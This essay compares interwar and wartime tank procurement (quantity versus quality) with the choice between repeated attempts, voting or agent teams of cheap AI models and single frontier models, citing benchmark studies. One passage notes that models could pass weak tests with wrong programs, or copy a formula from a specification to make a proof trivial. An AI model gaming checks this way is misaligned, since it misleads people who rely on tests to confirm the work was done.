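Kuo's claim that the tanks were equal is open to dispute. He acknowledges that the official history takes a less favourable view of British equipment and that German anti-tank guns were better, though he thinks British field artillery could have made up for that. A count of tanks at the start of a battle also doesn't account for breakdowns during the fighting.

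Flaws in tank design and doctrine made each other worse. A tank that cannot fire explosive shells depends heavily on nearby artillery, and British doctrine sent such tanks forward without enough of it. The evidence doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to each, but a shortage of tanks was not the main problem.

### The Soviet swarm of 1941

The Soviet Union came much closer than Britain to building a swarm. In the decade before the German invasion, its factories produced roughly 19,000 T-26 and BT tanks. The T-26 descended from a British Vickers design, and the BT was the fast tank that had impressed Martel in 1936. Both had thin armour, but most were much better armed than British light tanks, with a 45 mm gun that could destroy the majority of German tanks in 1941.

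Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about 3,500 tanks. The Red Army had 22,600, although many were far from the front. It received another 5,600 before the end of the year and lost 20,500, according to a later count by the Russian military.

The same figures give a reason to doubt that cheap tanks failed. The Red Army lost 73 per cent of its light tanks and 74 per cent of its medium tanks. Most of the medium tanks were T-34s, a new type with thicker armour and a more powerful gun than most of the German tanks they met. If thin armour had been the main reason for the disaster, the T-34s should have survived at a noticeably higher rate than the light tanks. The comparison is rough, since most of the T-34s came from the factories during the fighting and not all tanks faced the same enemy, but it points to causes that light and medium tanks shared.

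Poor maintenance was one reason for the Soviet tank losses. Shortly before the invasion, 29 per cent of the older tanks needed a complete overhaul and another 44 per cent needed substantial repairs. The 8th Mechanised Corps marched about 500 kilometres in the first days of the war and left nearly half its tanks along the way. Many crews had barely trained on the new models, and most tanks had no radio, so commanders signalled with flags. A retreating army also cannot recover its damaged tanks, so even a tank with only a broken track is permanently lost.

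The Soviet advantage in numbers was therefore much smaller in battle than on paper. Under Lanchester's square law, a larger force gains its full advantage only if its units fight at the same time, and Soviet commanders often could not get theirs to the same place in working order. This makes 1941 weaker evidence against swarms, since the Germans seldom had to face one. But the campaign shows how much maintenance and coordination a swarm needs, and an army that chooses cheap tanks to save money may not want to pay for either.

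### The T-34 and the Sherman

People who say that quantity won the Second World War usually point to the T-34 and the Sherman. The Soviet Union built more than 50,000 T-34s by the end of the war, and the United States built about 49,000 Shermans. Germany built about 6,000 Panthers and fewer than 2,000 of the heavier Tigers. Both German tanks had better guns and thicker frontal armour, but they were complicated and hard to keep running.

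The Sherman and the T-34 were cheap only compared with such machines. The Sherman weighed nearly three times as much as an A11, had a crew of five and could fire both armour-piercing and explosive shells. Both were all-round medium tanks, the class that Martel had thought too complicated and expensive for infantry support. Their makers cut costs by building a few designs in enormous numbers and simplifying manufacture. Soviet factories roughly halved the cost of a T-34 between 1941 and 1943.

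Some of the T-34's economies hurt its performance. The early version had a two-man turret, so the commander also had to aim the gun, and he lost sight of the wider battle while aiming. In 1944 the Soviets introduced a larger three-man turret and a better gun, which made the tank heavier and more complicated. They had decided that letting the commander focus on commanding was worth the added weight and complexity, even though their army put great value on numbers.

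Relying on numbers also meant that many crews died in their tanks. The Red Army lost about 45,000 medium tanks during the war, most of them T-34s, though it was able to replace them.

Britain came to depend on the Sherman. Coombs reports that it received 5,492 Shermans from the Americans in 1944, fewer than the 8,961 expected, while its own factories produced 3,142 front-line tanks. The Sherman was reliable, but the ordinary version's 75 mm gun could not pierce the front of a Panther at normal fighting ranges, so more Shermans helped only if some could get round to the Panther's side.

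The British fitted some Shermans with the much more powerful 17-pounder gun. They called this version the Firefly and usually put one with every three or four ordinary tanks. This was much like using a frontier model for the tasks that cheaper models fail.

The Allied victory can't show how much the choice of tank contributed, because the United States and the Soviet Union also had more steel and oil than Germany, and by 1944 the Western Allies controlled the air. Germany could not have matched their numbers whichever tank it built. The T-34 and the Sherman do support the narrower claim that large numbers were very valuable once each tank had a useful gun and reasonable armour and was reliable enough to reach the battle.

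### Martel's later verdict

While commanding the Royal Armoured Corps for part of the war, Martel disagreed with Bernard Montgomery, Britain's best-known field commander, about which tanks to build. Philip Magnus described the dispute in *A Fighter's Reminiscences* (1949), his Spectator review of Martel's memoirs. Montgomery wanted one tank of the Sherman type for every purpose, and the head of the army backed him. Martel wanted a cruiser for mobile work and a powerful infantry tank that could drive the enemy's heavy tanks off the battlefield. He believed Montgomery's policy had caused heavy and unnecessary losses in North Africa and Normandy.

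Magnus gave Martel's opinion great weight but wondered how far production difficulties had forced the decision. The Spectator's reviewer of Martel's earlier book, *Our Armoured Forces*, had more sympathy for Montgomery, who did not expect long defensive battles and so had less need of an infantry tank. Martel also had a personal stake in the argument, since in that book he blamed the failure to develop the best tanks on the abolition of the command he had held.

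Martel pointed out that in the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944, heavy German tanks had helped to break the American line but were unsuited to exploiting the gap. He took this as support for having two types of tank. The infantry tank he now had in mind was large and expensive, and it had to be able to destroy heavy tanks, which no number of A11s could have done.

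## When can many attempts by a weaker model match a stronger one?

Extra attempts don't help an AI model that never solves a task, just as extra A11s didn't help against a heavy tank. But a model that solves the task even occasionally can match a much better one by trying repeatedly, provided there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded.

### Coverage

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a particular task each time it tries, and one attempt does not affect the next. The probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. Researchers call the chance that at least one of the k attempts is correct the coverage:

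coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The last column of this table gives the number of attempts a model needs to match a frontier model that solves the task 60 per cent of the time in one attempt.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Coverage, 10 attempts | Coverage, 100 attempts | Attempts needed to match 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 18 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 92 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 916 |
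| 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

If one frontier attempt costs as much as ten by the cheaper model, the cheaper model breaks even when p, its success rate per attempt, is about 9 per cent, less than a sixth of the frontier model's rate. That fraction is larger when the frontier model is nearly perfect. To match a success rate of 99 per cent with ten attempts, the cheaper model needs a p of 37 per cent.

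The formula applies to one task at a time, so using a model's average score in it can be badly misleading. A model that scores 20 per cent on a set of tasks might have a 20 per cent chance on every one, so ten attempts at each would solve 89 per cent of them. Or it might always solve a fifth of the tasks and never the rest, so ten attempts at each would still solve only 20 per cent. Real models are somewhere between these two cases.

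### Thousands of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling popular. The study gave models of that time up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in mathematics and programming, and 250 at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from real software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. The best single-attempt system then available, which combined two frontier models, solved 43 per cent.

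Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by the DeepSeek model beat one attempt by either of the frontier models they tested in the same software. Those five attempts solved 29.6 per cent of the issues for $10.80, while GPT-4o solved 24 per cent for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51. If every issue had been equally hard for the DeepSeek model, the formula would have predicted 58 per cent from five attempts. The real figure was about half that because some issues were easy for the model and many were close to impossible.

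Which model did better depended on the task. For the same amount of computation, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on competitive programming problems. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

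The clearest evidence of a minimum capability came from the same programming problems. Gemma-2B, a tiny model, solved 0.02 per cent of them with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. Eight models from an older family, Pythia, solved none in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspected that these had seen too little computer code in training. Gemma-2B and the Pythia models would almost certainly all have failed on a single attempt, so a buyer has to test a cheap model with many attempts to find out whether repeated sampling is worthwhile.

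The software experiment used the same tests to pick out a successful attempt and to score the benchmark. A programmer with a new bug often has no such tests and would have to write them or read the attempts. The dollar figures leave out this work, which can cost more than the attempts.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's answers are right, and that the checker accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts all 500 right ones and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones. Only 51 per cent of the accepted answers are right. In general, if the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

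p / (p + f(1 − p))

This formula doesn't include k, the number of attempts, so more attempts make the checker more likely to accept something but don't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. A frontier model that is right 60 per cent of the time would do better with one attempt and no checker than the weak model does with one. If the frontier model used the same checker, 97 per cent of its accepted answers would be right, so a mediocre checker helps a strong model much more than a weak one. For 98 per cent of the weak model's accepted answers to be right, the checker would have to accept only one in a thousand of its wrong answers.

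Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming exercises, each with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. The basic tests served as the checker, and the thorough ones showed which of the accepted programs worked. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the thorough ones. For example, one exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. The basic tests used only whole numbers, so they accepted a program that converted decimals to whole numbers.

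For several of the weaker models, the programs that the checker accepted were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. With that checker, no budget would have let those models match GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if accepting a wrong program does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computation was free. A model solves the easy exercises in its first few tries, so later tries all go to hard exercises, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If the harm is large enough, it is best to make no attempts.

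These exercises were small and the models are now old, so the particular numbers won't carry over, but the ceiling will still apply because it follows from the arithmetic.

A checker can also reject right answers. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the benchmark itself listed as correct. Rejecting a right answer is usually less harmful than accepting a wrong one, because it only wastes an attempt and doesn't put a wrong answer into use.

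Proof checkers come closest to catching every wrong answer. Lean, the most widely used of them in AI research, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so extra attempts can only help. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs together with Lean proofs that the programs met their specifications. With 16 agents per problem and up to 32 rounds of feedback each, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74 per cent of one benchmark and GPT-5 solved 65 per cent. In a different arrangement, GPT-5 solved 58 per cent with 128 agents per problem. A version that paired GPT-5 with Goedel Prover, a smaller model trained to write proofs, solved only 41 per cent, even with four times as many agents and the same nearly perfect checker.

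A valid proof shows only that a program matches its specification. Some of the benchmark's specifications contained a formula that already computed the answer, so a model could copy the formula into its program, which made the proof trivial. To stop this, Gloeckle and colleagues set rules about how the program had to work and enforced them with a language model, which, unlike the proof checker, can make mistakes.

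Open-ended work such as an essay, a business plan or the design of a large program has no checker like Lean, so another model usually acts as judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Model judges are therefore too lenient on weaker models' attempts, which most need a good checker.

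### Voting

Without a checker, a buyer can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. The mathematical case for this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states that his theorem applies when an odd number of voters choose independently between two options and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority's probability of being right then rises toward certainty as the group grows.

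If 101 voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they are each right 40 per cent of the time, that falls to about 2 per cent. Voting therefore makes a group of weak voters much less accurate than any one of its members.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win a vote. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time, voting can pick the right answer when the mistakes are spread over dozens of different answers, but will fail when half of the attempts make the same mistake.

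Voting therefore requires more of a model than coverage does, because one correct answer in a thousand is enough with a perfect checker but loses in a vote. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts at competition mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, the small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They had no automatic checker for these problems, so they tried selecting answers by voting and with a second model trained to score them. The largest improvement from either method over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, even though the model had produced a right answer to nearly every problem.

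More votes stop helping because all the attempts come from the same model. Attempts at one question are independent, like tosses of a biased coin, but more of them only reveal the model's bias more precisely. A vote will find the right answer after a few dozen attempts if that is the model's most common answer, and otherwise it will settle on a wrong one.

### When models make the same mistakes

Using different models should help, since each brings a different coin. How much it helps depends on how often they are wrong about the same questions. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If every pair among n voters has correlation r between their errors, the group carries as much information as

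n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. For 100 voters with a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 100/30.7, or about 3.3. A thousand such voters also come to about 3.3, because the total can never exceed 1/r.

How often the majority is right depends on how the errors cluster as well as on the number of effective voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses a simple model in which questions vary in difficulty, but each is equally hard for all the voters. If voters in that model are right 60 per cent of the time on average and their errors correlate at 0.3, the majority is right only about 64 per cent of the time even with an unlimited number of voters, compared with 98 per cent for Condorcet's 101 independent voters. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a different kind of clustering, in which the error rate of the vote levels off above zero however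 many models join.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. *Unanimously Bullish* compared the trading calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, models from three different companies, and found a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9 per cent of the time, while independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models forecasting 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier work on other questions.

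In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8. On two related sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving the more accurate models more weight barely helped.

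That study counted the answer most of 100 people chose as the right one, and many of the items are ambiguous. Some of the models' "shared mistakes" may be readings that a sizeable minority of people also held. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

The broadest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. That baseline is a little unfair, since a good exam question has one tempting wrong answer that people would fall for too, but shared errors make voting less effective whatever their cause.

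Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had nothing else in common. This gives groups of weak models a small advantage, because their errors vary somewhat more than those of strong models. The finding also suggests that cheap models' errors will become less varied as the models improve.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

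A buyer could spend a fixed budget on more attempts by the best model or on attempts by several different ones. Suppose model A always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks and fails the rest, while model B always solves 50, including 15 that A can't. Ten more attempts by A would still leave the total at 70, but one attempt by each model would raise it to 85 if a checker could identify the correct answers. Without a checker, the buyer could see where A and B disagree but not which is right, and would do best to use A's answer every time.

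*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found almost exactly this pattern with 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, though with that many models some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

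A majority vote is sometimes more accurate than any single voter. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), several AI classifiers judged whether speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Their majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any one classifier. According to *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), earlier research shows that a group gains when its members make different mistakes and loses when some members are much less accurate than others, but few researchers have tested how well these two factors predict the size of the gain.

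When cheap models are added to a frontier model, the members of the group differ widely in accuracy. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. A single answer from the large model was right 64.3 per cent of the time. The small model stayed below 53 per cent in every arrangement tested, including voting, even when it used more computation than the large model's single answer.

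Wunderlich and colleagues also tested groups in which several models propose answers and another combines them. Three large proposers scored 70.1 per cent. Three large and two small proposers scored 67.5 per cent, so the extra models seem to have lowered accuracy. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 2.6 points could be chance, but accuracy fell steadily as small models replaced more of the large ones.

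Mixing different models of similar quality is more promising. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that copies of one small model agreed almost completely on hard multiple-choice questions before exchanging any messages. The correlation was about 0.97, so thirty copies were worth little more than one. Mixing three model families of about the same size was the only change they tried that raised the ceiling. Almost nobody has compared such a mixture with repeated attempts by the best model at the same price. Until more comparisons exist, the sensible default is to mix models if a good checker is available and otherwise to repeat the best model.

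### A million steps without a mistake

The most impressive result for cheap models comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves required, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves.

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves has a 37 per cent chance of making a thousand moves without error, and practically no chance of making a million. The error rate also rises over long runs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models become more likely to make mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes, and that this happens to larger models too. The leading models of 2025 failed the puzzle when it had more than about eight disks.

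In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues completed all the moves for 20 disks using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. They gave each agent a single move to make. The agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with its move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent. Apart from the previous move, no agent saw the history of the game or the other agents' reasoning, so old mistakes could not pile up in its prompt.

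Several agents answered independently at each step, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong agents give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose agents are right 99 per cent of the time. If the system requires a lead of three votes before choosing a move, it picks a wrong one about once in a million steps, and the chance of a perfect game is 34 per cent. If it requires a lead of four, the chance is 99 per cent. Raising the required lead by one vote cuts the error rate by a factor of about a hundred, so the system can complete a task roughly a hundred times as long with the same chance of success.

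This makes reliability cheap. For s steps at a price of c per answer, the expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (v(2p − 1))

where v is the share of answers that the system does not throw out. With p at 99 per cent, a lead of four and no discarded answers, this comes to about 4.1 answers per step. A near-certain perfect game costs about four times as much as a single pass with no voting, which would almost certainly fail.

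The saving depends on splitting the job as finely as possible. If each agent had to make 100 moves in a row, two agents would rarely produce the same correct sequence, and the cost would rise by a factor of 2.7. With 1,000 moves per agent, it would rise by a factor of about 23,000.

Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by testing candidates on a sample of steps and putting the results into the cost formula. GPT-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token of the commercial models, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, made the fewest errors, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost of the three. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, had an even lower projected cost, but the service that ran it was less dependable. A more expensive model would have raised the total cost even if it had never made a mistake, because it would still have had to answer a million times.

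Correlated errors were the main danger here too. The system threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that it came from a confused agent, and asked again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Discarding the suspect answers made it less common for the first two votes on a step both to be wrong.

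One step still needed 18 votes. Several agents had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. They disagreed about where disk 13 would end up, so the system counted their answers as two different candidates. This split the votes for the wrong move and probably helped the right answer win.

### Why the puzzle suits small units

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the company laboratory where most of the team worked, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan". Every agent's instructions included the plan. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that did not involve that disk. Repeating these two rules is enough to solve the puzzle.

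Several other features of the puzzle helped. An agent needs only a short list of disks and the previous move, even half a million moves into the game. Every step has one right answer, so the system can count votes by looking for identical replies. The steps are about equally hard, and the model got nearly all of them right, far more than the half that voting requires. The team also knew the right moves in advance, so it could measure the error rate cheaply before paying for the full run.

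A short computer program can solve the puzzle instantly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say they wanted to test whether models can carry out very long tasks, not to find a solution. That is a fair aim, but it limits how far the result applies to the choice between cheap models and frontier models. The cheap model cost less under a rule that a model had to make every move. A stronger model allowed to write and run code would not have needed a million calls.

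In a smaller experiment, the team had agents work out for themselves how to multiply large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and they kept splitting until one agent could handle each piece. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones, well above what the same model managed alone. This goes beyond following instructions, though multiplication also splits neatly and has one right answer.

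Most of the work people want from agents is harder to split into steps and settle by vote. A programmer who asks for a new feature can't list the edits it will take, and two good versions of the feature may share almost no code, so choosing the most common answer wouldn't work. Each edit may also depend on many earlier decisions that don't fit into a short summary.

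## On equal budgets, do teams of agents beat a single agent?

Voting can't settle most long jobs, so developers divide them among agents that exchange messages. These teams often beat a single agent, but they often do more thinking too. If each of five agents thinks for as long as one agent would alone, the team does five times as much thinking, and a single agent might have done just as well given that much time. Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat with a model, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many.

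An equal-budget comparison gives each side the same amount of tokens, computation or money. It can test whether a team beats a single agent running the same model, which measures the value of dividing the work. It can also test whether a team of small models beats one large model, which is closer to Martel's choice. People often confuse these two questions, but a team could easily win one comparison and lose the other.

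### What a message can carry

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to beat a team of the same model, which Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set out. Let Y be the right answer to a question. Let C be everything a single agent has in front of it, including its own reasoning so far, and let M be the messages that the members of a team pass on. Whoever writes the messages works from C, so M depends on the answer only through C. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

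I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C holds about the answer. A summary can leave things out, but it can't add anything about the answer that was not in the original.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. Suppose the last agent in a team reads only the messages and gets 70 per cent of answers right. A single agent with the full context could write itself the same messages and give the same answers, so it could also get 70 per cent right, and it might do better by rereading the full context. The best possible use of the full context is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible use of the messages.

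The proof is sound, but it assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. Real models overlook facts in the middle of long texts and get distracted by irrelevant ones. The inequality also measures only information, not the work of extracting it. In this sense a page with a long multiplication problem already contains the product, but giving a model the product saves it the work of calculating it. If the members of a team can search the web, their messages may also include facts that were never in C.

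The argument therefore supports a prediction more than a conclusion about which is better. A single agent should do better when the material is clean and short enough for it to follow, and a team should catch up when a single agent starts to lose track of it.

### Matched thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require a chain of facts. One question in the MuSiQue collection, for example, asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed, so a model has to identify the band, then the city, then the castle. They used MuSiQue questions with four links and a second collection, FRAMES, and gave the models no tools.

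Each system had a cap on its thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. The single agent could use the whole allowance in one pass, while the members of a team had to share it. Tran and Kiela tried five kinds of team. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers do them in order and another agent combines the results. The subtask design runs separate pieces in parallel. In the roles design, two agents try to answer the whole question, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls. In the debate design, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In the ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

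The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
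| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

A hundred tokens is too few for useful reasoning under any design. From 500 upwards the single agent has the best average, but its lead over the best team is only three points at 1,000 tokens and almost nothing at 10,000. On average, dividing the work doesn't seem to have helped the teams or hurt them much. The results also varied by model. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model scored lower in debate than alone (36.0 per cent against 41.7), while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, scored higher (45.8 against 42.8). Tran and Kiela count the single agent as the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest.

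The systems did not have to use their full token budgets. With 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question when it worked alone and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. Google's interface makes these counts approximate, but the single agent seems to have won with about half as many thinking tokens.

Of 1,175 of these questions, the single Gemini agent alone got 124 right, and the team alone got 72 right. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question. This helped when the single agent had settled on an answer too early, but it also led the team away from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team's reasoning included the right answer but its final answer did not.

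To test the prediction about lost context, Tran and Kiela damaged the text they gave to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70 per cent the sequential team was clearly better. Blanking out tokens had a similar effect. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent kept its lead throughout. Of their tests, this one is probably the closest to an agent's cluttered working history.

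Wunderlich and colleagues got a different result with Llama 3.1 70B. Using up to about twenty times the computation of a single answer, voting scored 68.7 per cent, debate 70.0 and a layered team 71.4. In the layered team, copies of the model proposed answers, then read and improved on one another's. The differences are small, since each score is uncertain by about three points, but the pattern held across many set-ups.

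Using a team of agents probably helped because Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to think at length before it answers. When Wunderlich and colleagues asked it to keep revising its own answer, it did worse than on its first try. Working in a team gave it a way to use extra computation. Most newer models can already do that alone, so Tran and Kiela's result is the better guide to them, at least for questions that need no tools.

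### Gains and losses by type of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested tool-using agents on real tasks. (This is not the Kim who measured shared errors.) The revised study covers 260 combinations of model, team design and task. It uses nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and had their outputs joined, workers under a coordinator, peers that debated, and a hybrid with a coordinator and some discussion between workers. The changes in the table are relative, so the 80.8 per cent gain in finance is a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks.

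| Task | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Over all tasks and designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent, but the effect depends so heavily on the task that this average is of almost no use to a buyer. In the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in order and covered less. An agent making a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, only has to look up the recipe,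 move the stone into place and craft the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though both were already easy to see, and used much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues matched the systems' reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt on average, but the total budgets were probably not equal. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a team with a coordinator took about 28. The two had almost the same overall success rate, but the single agent had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens may therefore explain some of the teams' gain in finance, and they make the teams' losses elsewhere look worse.

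The study's best-known finding is that once a single agent can do about 45 per cent of a set of tasks, adding more agents helps little or makes results worse. In the software and command-line tests, this held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, though each combination was tried on only 20 tasks.

The statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. Its equation represents the effect as an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, and that term did not hold up under the paper's stricter checks. The link between a single agent's score and a team's did hold up, but it shows only that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for several. The rule also has exceptions. Teams of peers did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where the single agent already scored 62.9 per cent, and a coordinator hurt performance on command-line tasks, where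 the single agent scored 34.4 per cent.

If the rule is roughly right, better models will weaken the case for teams on any fixed set of tasks. But people give better models harder work, and a single agent may again score low enough on that work for a team to help.

Adding agents also helps less beyond a certain team size. In a smaller test by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five under a coordinator. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a November study of agents building web applications, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising as the team grew, and the buyer pays for the total, so a team of eight is not necessarily the cheapest.

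### Agents that build on one another's work

Most of these teams pass on summaries or finished answers. One kind of team in Gloeckle and colleagues' work on programs with machine-checked proofs shared more useful information. It split each proof into smaller claims and gave them to separate agents. An agent that found its claim impossible to prove could ask for a change to the program, and proofs of the other claims carried over where they still applied.

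This kept extra computation useful for much longer. With GPT-5, continuing with one team worked better than starting a second from scratch until about 1,200 model calls. For a single agent repeatedly correcting its own proof, starting over became the better choice after only 22 calls.

The shared work still didn't make the teams better overall. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74 per cent of the main set of problems with separate attempts but only 67 per cent as a team, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 also did worse as teams. Only Gemini 3 Pro improved, from 55.6 to 57.7 per cent. The teams had up to 1,024 turns per problem and the separate attempts only 512, so a smaller budget can't explain the teams' lower scores.

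Teams may be more valuable on proofs too long for one run. A team running on Opus took 357 agents in all to verify a version of heapsort, a sorting method that is hard to prove correct. People had first divided the program into three parts and written a specification for each, so even here the agents did not do all of the planning.

### Small teams against a large model

The comparison between model sizes is harder to settle because researchers have held different things equal. Wunderlich and colleagues held computation equal, using an estimate of processing time. No arrangement of their small Llama model matched a single answer from the large one, and with equal computation the best arrangement fell short by about 13 percentage points. The researchers had compressed both models to save memory, which may have hurt the smaller one more.

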